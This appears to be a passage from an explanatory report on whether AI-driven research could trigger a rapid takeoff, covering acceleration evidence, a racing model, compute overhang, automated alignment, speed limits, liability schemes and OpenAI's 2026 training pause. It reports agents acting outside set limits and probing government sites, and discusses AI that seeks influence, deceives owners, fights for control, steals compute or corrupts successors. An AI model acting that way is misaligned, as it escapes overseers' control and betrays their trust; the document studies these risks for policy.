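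Progress can also seem to accelerate because a different company comes to dominate the figures. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, notes that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. As Anthropic's share of their combined revenue increased, the combined growth rate rose, and it would have risen even if neither company had sped up. Similarly, the industry's best benchmark score could start rising faster because a company that was already improving faster took the lead.

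*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 30 November 2025) makes the broadest sceptical claim, that no AI had ever shown sustained, open-ended self-improvement without people. According to the paper, experiments had brought modest gains that levelled off after a cycle or two, and human researchers had designed every major new architecture. El Louadi also points to falling returns. Annual spending on AI research rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025.

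The MMLU comparison is misleading because scores can't go above 100%. A rise of 16.1 points from 44% removes 29% of the remaining errors, but a rise of 3.6 points from 90% removes 36%. Other parts of the paper's case are out of date. Since it appeared, Claude agents have designed every experiment in a research project, and METR has estimated that AI accounts for most of a doubling in one company's pace.

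El Louadi's central claim has held up better. People at OpenAI still set research priorities and decide which results to pursue, and Anthropic's supervision project ended after one problem, which people had chosen. *What Improves, Who Drives It* adds that a system can keep producing better agents while its method of improving them stays the same. A series of better models therefore doesn't show that AI is getting better at making improvements.

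### Replies and forecasts

Anthropic answers the point about judgement by arguing that AI research seldom advances through great new ideas. Most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and AI systems are already good at that work. People could then spend their time choosing directions, each steering far more research than before. This is a good reason to expect faster progress, but not endless acceleration, because the choices left to people would eventually limit how fast research could go.

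In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) tells those who see no acceleration that part of it is not visible in public models. Adding Anthropic's recent internal models raised the estimated pace from about 1.7 to 1.9 times the earlier pace. He notes that even specialists were surprised, including Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but he allows that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear.

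Mowshowitz also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extended the trend in Anthropic's internal figures. If the trend continues, Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, and that research could be close to fully automated by the end of the year. OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, predicted in 2025 that one was a few years away. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations that AI will be able to do months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. None of these dates is a forecast of a FOOM, because automated research could still have steeply diminishing returns.

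Cunningham and colleagues are more cautious. They calculated that the feedback from AI was still too weak to sustain an acceleration by itself, though they don't rule out such an acceleration in the near future. They also warn that better algorithms have depended on growth in computing power in the past, and that shortages of electricity or capital could slow that growth. Chan and colleagues think the newest systems are probably getting close to the threshold.

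Chan and colleagues also think companies may automate AI research before most other work, because it happens on computers and has many clear measures of success. But measuring success can be slow, because a new training method may look good in small experiments and fail in a large one that takes weeks.

### What the start of a FOOM would look like

A lasting speed-up and the start of a FOOM could look identical for the first year. They would differ in what happened next.

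| Measurement | Steady speed-up | Start of a FOOM | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of progress in successive half-years, with the old pace as 1 | 1, 2, 2, 2 | 1, 2, 4, 8 | METR's average for one company over about a year |
| Yearly software gains, adjusted for growth in staff and chips | Level off | Keep rising | No regular figures |
| Extra research speed from each new model | Shrinks | Stays large or grows | Mainly staff surveys |
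| Time needed for each round of improvement | Stops falling | Keeps falling | Release dates, which leave out internal models |

The adjustment for staff and chips matters because a company that buys twice as many chips can make faster progress without any feedback from AI. Cunningham and colleagues therefore want companies to publish how quickly their algorithms become more efficient, and how they divide research spending among people, data, experiments and running AI systems that do research. They also ask what share of technical advances AI produces. This would be more informative than the share of code AI writes, since one new training method can matter more than a million lines of routine software.

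Anthropic's September figures include a snapshot of how the company allocates computing power, which covers part of this list. Chan and colleagues judged that company reporting was still incomplete and uneven. They also want to know how long training runs and experiments take, which tasks still need people, and how much each of these factors limits progress. METR saw some of this evidence at Anthropic, but the public can't use it to work out whether the next doubling of the pace would come sooner than the last.

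## What would make a fast transition safer (2013–2026)

If a FOOM began, governments would have little time to write rules for it. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare their responses now and put them into effect as evidence comes in. Most of the available measures would slow AI progress or let people pause it. The case for these measures depends on the common view that a slower takeoff would be safer, which is probably right but has some exceptions.

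### Is slower safer?

A slower takeoff gives developers more practice before the first critical try, and they discover more of their mistakes while the damage is small. Ord adds that self-improvement could make each new model a bigger jump from the last. Society would then get no chance to learn from the harms of moderately powerful systems.

Institutions need time too, especially where defence depends on factories and hospitals. Chan and colleagues think AI could speed up attack and defence about equally in computer security. In biology, AI might help design viruses and vaccines equally fast, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, ship it and give it to each patient.

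But a slow takeoff gives criminals and governments more years to misuse powerful AI. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished the risk of staying in a dangerous situation, which grows with time, from the risk of taking a single dangerous step. Suppose misuse has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and misaligned AI has a 20% chance of causing one if the transition takes one year but only 5% if it takes ten. The total risk is then about 21% for the fast transition and 14% for the slow one. If the chance from misuse is 2% each year instead, the total is about 22% either way.

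In his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, Christiano described how a slow takeoff could also go wrong without any sudden event. AI is best at pursuing goals that people can measure, so a police force might use it to reduce the number of reported crimes, whether or not anyone is safer. Life might seem to improve for years while people lost the ability to understand or correct the systems running their institutions. Some of those systems might also have learned to seek influence because it helped them do well in training. They could behave well until a war or a natural disaster made many of them fail at once.

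This means extra years help only if people use them, and in Christiano's story there may never be an obvious moment to act. But that isn't a reason to prefer a fast takeoff, which could bring the same failures in less time.

### The racing model

A slow takeoff also lets more competitors catch up, and competitors may neglect safety to get ahead. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built a small mathematical model of such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013).

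In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ (mu), and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. When μ is large, winning depends much more on ability than on skipping precautions.

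A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. The team doesn't care who wins when *e* is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own safety level.

In one case, two teams have μ and *e* both equal to 1, and neither knows its own ability or its rival's. If they choose the same *s*, each wins half the time. A team that lowers its *s* by 0.01 becomes about 0.01 more likely to win, which raises its expected payoff by about 0.01 × *s*, because a win has value only if the AI works. But in the half of cases in which it would have won anyway, its AI is now 0.01 more likely to cause a disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.01 × ½. These effects balance when *s* is ½, so the chance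 of disaster is 50%.

With five teams, each wins only a fifth of the time, so the cost of carelessness falls to 0.01 × ⅕. Safety drops to ⅕ and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. In general,

*s* = μ/(*en*)

up to a maximum of 1. Each new rival makes a team less careful because the team's own precautions are less likely to matter.

If each team knows only its own ability, weak teams take more risks than strong ones. If every team's ability is known to all, the strongest team always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by *e*. If it were any more careful, the second team would have a reason to drop its own precautions and overtake it. The table shows the chance of disaster when μ is 1.

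| What each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Its own ability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's ability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

In every column, the risk is lowest when teams don't know anyone's ability, including their own, and in every row it falls as enmity decreases. Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, but it can also make it safer. If teams know only their own ability, *e* is 0.5 and μ is 5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that situation, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

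The finding about ignorance is hard to apply. *ai race*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, warns that teams that believed the finding might become secretive, which would make it harder for them to trust one another. Armstrong and colleagues made a similar point. Trust lowers enmity, so a policy of secrecy could raise the risk by weakening trust, while also lowering the risk by keeping teams ignorant.

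Nobody can measure μ or *e* for real companies, so the percentages mean little by themselves. The model also assumes that each team knows how much risk it is taking, but a team that wrongly believed its AI was safe would be careless even without a rival.

### One project or many?

In the model, a single team has no rivals, so it takes every precaution and the chance of disaster is zero. This is the simplest argument for merging AI projects into one, but it relies on the model's assumption that full precautions always work. If nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, a project without rivals could take every known precaution and still fail.

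A merger may also leave the most hostile rivals outside. If American companies formed one project, it would still compete with China, and governments may fear each other more than companies do. In the model, when no team knows anyone's ability and μ is 1, the risk is 50% with five teams and an enmity of 0.4, and a merger that left two teams with an enmity of 1 would not reduce it.

In the model, any working AI also counts as a success, whoever controls it. A project with a decisive strategic advantage could use a perfectly obedient AI to take over a country or the world. Chan and colleagues argue that existing checks on power work only while nobody can vastly out-think and outperform everyone else. A ruler would also need the cooperation of fewer soldiers and officials once AI could do their work. A rival state that expected such a takeover might attack first.

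Suppose a merger cuts the chance of an AI disaster from 20% to 10%. But if there is no disaster, the chance that the winners use the AI to seize power rises from 5% to 20%. The overall chance of either a disaster or a seizure of power then rises from 24% to 28%. So a single project is attractive if the main danger is haste rather than abuse.

In *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman write that competition helps prevent a concentration of power. The point is sound, though OpenAI has an obvious interest in making it. Keeping several projects and reducing the enmity between them would lower the risk of a race without giving one group all the power. Armstrong and colleagues suggest sharing discoveries and agreeing on common aims.

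### Building sooner to make takeoff slower

Altman had earlier defended building AI soon in his February 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*. He argued that short timelines made a slow takeoff more likely because there would be less of a computing overhang, meaning fewer spare chips for a new method to use at once.

Suppose that the world's stock of AI chips doubles every year and that a method for building human-level AI would already work on today's chips. If developers found the method in four years, they could run 16 times as many copies on the first day as if they found it now. The later discovery would give the world more time beforehand but make the change more sudden.

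The argument assumes that chips would accumulate at the same rate whether or not anyone built better AI. But companies buy AI chips because they expect AI to make money. Nvidia's data-centre sales rose from about $15 billion in the financial year ending in January 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT, to about $115 billion two years later. Higher prices explain some of this growth, but better AI clearly brought more investment in chips. In February 2024, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Altman himself was seeking up to $7 trillion to expand chip production.

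If early progress makes the stock of chips quadruple every year instead of doubling, it reaches 16 times today's level in two years instead of four. Building AI sooner would then start the takeoff with fewer chips but add new ones faster during it. The overall effect could go either way, and experience from 2023 to 2025 suggests that the extra investment is large.

An overhang is a better argument against a long pause in training than against a short one, if the chip factories keep running. If the stock of chips doubles every year, it grows by about 1% in a week but 32-fold in five years. A long pause would therefore need to cover chip production too, or end gradually.

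### AI systems that align their successors

If research became ten times faster, human safety researchers would struggle to keep up, so developers plan to have AI do much of the safety research too. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team that would build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and use it to help align much stronger systems. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, but disbanded the team in May 2024. Anthropic later ran a small trial of the idea, in which agents studied how weak models can supervise strong ones.

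The plan needs safety research to speed up about as much as research on AI's abilities. Ord thinks self-improvement would probably speed up the work that creates risks more than the work that reduces them. One reason is that safety research is harder to hand over completely to AI.

Suppose two projects each take 100 days. The first makes a model faster, and a computer checks the result. The second examines whether the model deceives its users, and it takes 90 days of research and 10 days for people to review the findings. If AI makes research ten times faster but people review at the same speed, the first project takes 10 days. The second takes 19 days, 9 for research and 10 for review, so it is only 5.3 times as fast as before. Even if research becomes a hundred times faster, the second project still takes almost 11 days.

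The company could keep its reviews in step with the model by waiting for each review to finish before making the model any stronger. Each round would then take 19 days instead of 10, so the company would complete 19 rounds in a year, while a rival that skipped the reviews would complete 36. Careful companies would find it hard to keep waiting unless an agreement bound their rivals too.

A company could save the 10 days by having AI do the reviews, but only if it could trust the reviewers. Chan and colleagues call the reliable use of AI for oversight an unsolved problem and note that recent systems have become harder to oversee. They also worry that people who do less of the research will lose the skill to spot problems.

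Adding AI reviewers helps less than it seems. If three independent reviewers each miss a hidden fault 10% of the time, all three will miss it in one case in a thousand. Three copies of one model may all miss the same faults, so together they could still miss one in ten. Models from different companies would probably be more independent, though they learn from much of the same text.

A mistake about the first trusted system could also become permanent. Ord points out that one misaligned AI might deliberately corrupt every AI that came after it. The plan therefore has the best chance if AI spends a long period able to do useful safety research but still too weak to hide its aims well, so that people can check its work. A sudden jump in ability could shorten or eliminate that period.

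### Speed limits and inspectors

Ord lists several ways to restrict self-improvement, including monthly limits on capability gains, compulsory pauses at set levels of capability, and bans on some methods. Governments could impose these by law, or companies could adopt them as policy. Chan and colleagues also suggest limiting capability gains in a given period, and requiring companies to meet certain conditions before they continue, such as good monitoring of their automated research.

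A speed limit could do little harm if no FOOM came. Chan and colleagues start their example by assuming that software efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, which is an improvement of about 17% a month. A limit of 20% a month wouldn't affect a company at that pace. If progress became ten times faster, software would improve almost fivefold a month, and the limit would prevent most of that improvement.

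Any such limit requires a measure of capability. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-author of the Chan paper, proposed perplexity as a shared measure for industry-wide limits (Stanciuc 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower score means better predictions. Pachocki wanted companies to stop at a first limit until they could monitor their models well enough.

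Jared Kaplan, a cofounder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). He noted that each company tests its models on its own private code, so their perplexity scores aren't comparable. He also showed that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 had almost the same perplexity, although they scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. The gain came from reinforcement learning, which happens after the stage that perplexity measures, so a limit on perplexity alone would have missed one of the largest recent jumps in AI ability. Kaplan warned that such a limit might also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thought might be more dangerous.

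Governments would also need to know what happens inside the companies. Chan and colleagues say current reporting rules either don't properly cover AI that companies use in their own research or don't specify what companies must report. They want governments to consider requiring companies to report standard figures on AI's share of research contributions and the pace of progress, as well as any incidents and who decides to give a new system more responsibility. Independent auditors could test systems before a company used them internally, or work inside the company as nuclear inspectors do at power stations.

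Developers could share these figures with auditors and governments but not with rivals. Keeping them from rivals matters if Armstrong and colleagues are right that teams take more risks when they know one another's abilities. It would also address the concern about rivals that led Anthropic to redact METR's report.

To enforce a limit, governments could require data centres to be able to pause particular research jobs, and international agreements would need a way to detect cheating. This is harder than counting missiles, because satellite images can reveal a large data centre but not what its chips are doing, and a software intelligence explosion could happen without any new buildings. Chan and colleagues want governments to fund research on verification and to start with easier steps, such as telling one another about incidents.

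Politics is at least as big an obstacle. In September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to share information on AI dangers. Trump later said the United States wouldn't be "putting on brakes", according to Condon (2026) in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*.

Even limits that work would delay medical treatments and other benefits of AI. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could use badly written rules to slow every company except a favourite. A limit that held back only the leaders would also let others catch up. The leaders are three months ahead of the best open-weight model, so a six-month halt could wipe out their lead and leave more teams in a close race when it ended.

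### Hanson's liability scheme

Hanson (2023) wanted a policy that would help a lot if the risk of FOOM was high and have few drawbacks if it was low. His *Foom Liability* proposed that AI owners should pay for certain harms even if they had been careful, as the owners of dynamite or pet tigers do. AI owners would also have to carry insurance, because the damage could exceed everything they own.

His main idea was to punish near misses. A FOOM that kills everyone requires many things to go wrong together, so he expected many more cases in which only some of them did. For example, an AI might try to deceive its owners and fail. The damages would be

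*D* = (*M* + *H*) × *F*^*N*

where *H* is the harm to the victims and lawmakers choose *M*, which is above 0, and *F*, which is above 1. *N* is the number of the following conditions that helped to cause the harm:

- the AI was improving itself
- it acted as an agent
- it could do a wide range of tasks
- it deliberately deceived people
- its owners monitored it negligently
- its values changed greatly
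- it fought its owners for control of itself
- it stole other people's property.

Suppose *M* is $10 million and *F* is 2, and an AI agent steals $1 million worth of computing time by deceiving people while its owners aren't paying attention. Four of the eight conditions apply, so the owners owe $11 million × 2⁴ = $176 million. If all eight applied, they would owe about $2.8 billion for the same theft. A company would therefore have a strong reason to prevent small incidents that resemble the start of a FOOM.

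Insurance would also put a price on disagreements about risk. An insurer that saw a 1% yearly chance of a $100 billion claim would have to charge at least $1 billion a year to cover it. If it put the chance at 0.01%, $10 million would be enough. *foom liability*, a reply on LessWrong, says its author first took the scheme for a near-total ban but came to prefer it to a pause. Its version would require the most ambitious developers to carry $10 billion to $100 billion of cover. But insurers would have very little data for setting prices and might refuse to offer cover.

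A commenter on the LessWrong post objected that liability applies to harms, not risks. A company that took a terrible gamble and got lucky would pay nothing, since Hanson's formula applies only after some harm. Legal scholars have looked for ways around part of this problem. AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024) discusses a proposal to let people sue over nearly catastrophic disasters. LawAI similarly argues for punitive damages when a small harm suggests that the same system could easily have caused a catastrophe too big for anyone to insure.

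All these schemes depend on near misses happening and becoming known. An AI that waited until it was nearly certain to win might never cause one. Heavy penalties would also give companies a reason to hide the incidents that regulators most need to hear about. Yudkowsky, who expects little warning, still said he could see Hanson's scheme "actually helping" if governments enforced it worldwide.

### When a developer stopped

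Voluntary pauses looked unlikely in early 2026. Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control, but it withdrew the promise in February, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped while others continued, less careful companies would determine the pace of development. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that the leading companies had signed a joint letter on "pacing" AI development, but that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was stopping.

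A month later, in late September, OpenAI halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models after agents had acted outside the limits the company had set for them. It resumed on 1 October. Condon reports that this was OpenAI's second halt in three months and that the company expected to pause again as new problems emerged. During the halt, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before any leading model continued reinforcement learning. Ideally these would be safety cases, evidence-based arguments about risk like those in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI admitted it couldn't yet make them as rigorous.

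OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes what changed afterwards. Leading models now train without live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test the barriers around them. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. The company also reviews each model before it moves from research to staff use, and again before release.

The episode fits the argument for a slower takeoff well. Agents misbehaved visibly without causing a catastrophe, and OpenAI had time to stop and improve its safeguards. But OpenAI decided for itself when it was safe to resume, and it would have had no reason to stop a model that hid its aims.

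OpenAI said that the pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and Altman and Brockman cited this to argue for rules that all developers share. They proposed evolving limits on how capable AI may become relative to people, with proof of sufficient safeguards at each new threshold. In a commentary with the same title as their post, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) called this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since a safeguard requirement can stop a project that doesn't meet it. But until the companies agree on the thresholds and on who checks them, each can decide for itself that it has passed.

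Faster research would make such pauses harder to repeat. OpenAI's halt lasted less than two weeks, which is a small loss at today's pace. If research were ten times faster, a company that halted for even one week would lose as much progress as it now makes in ten weeks.
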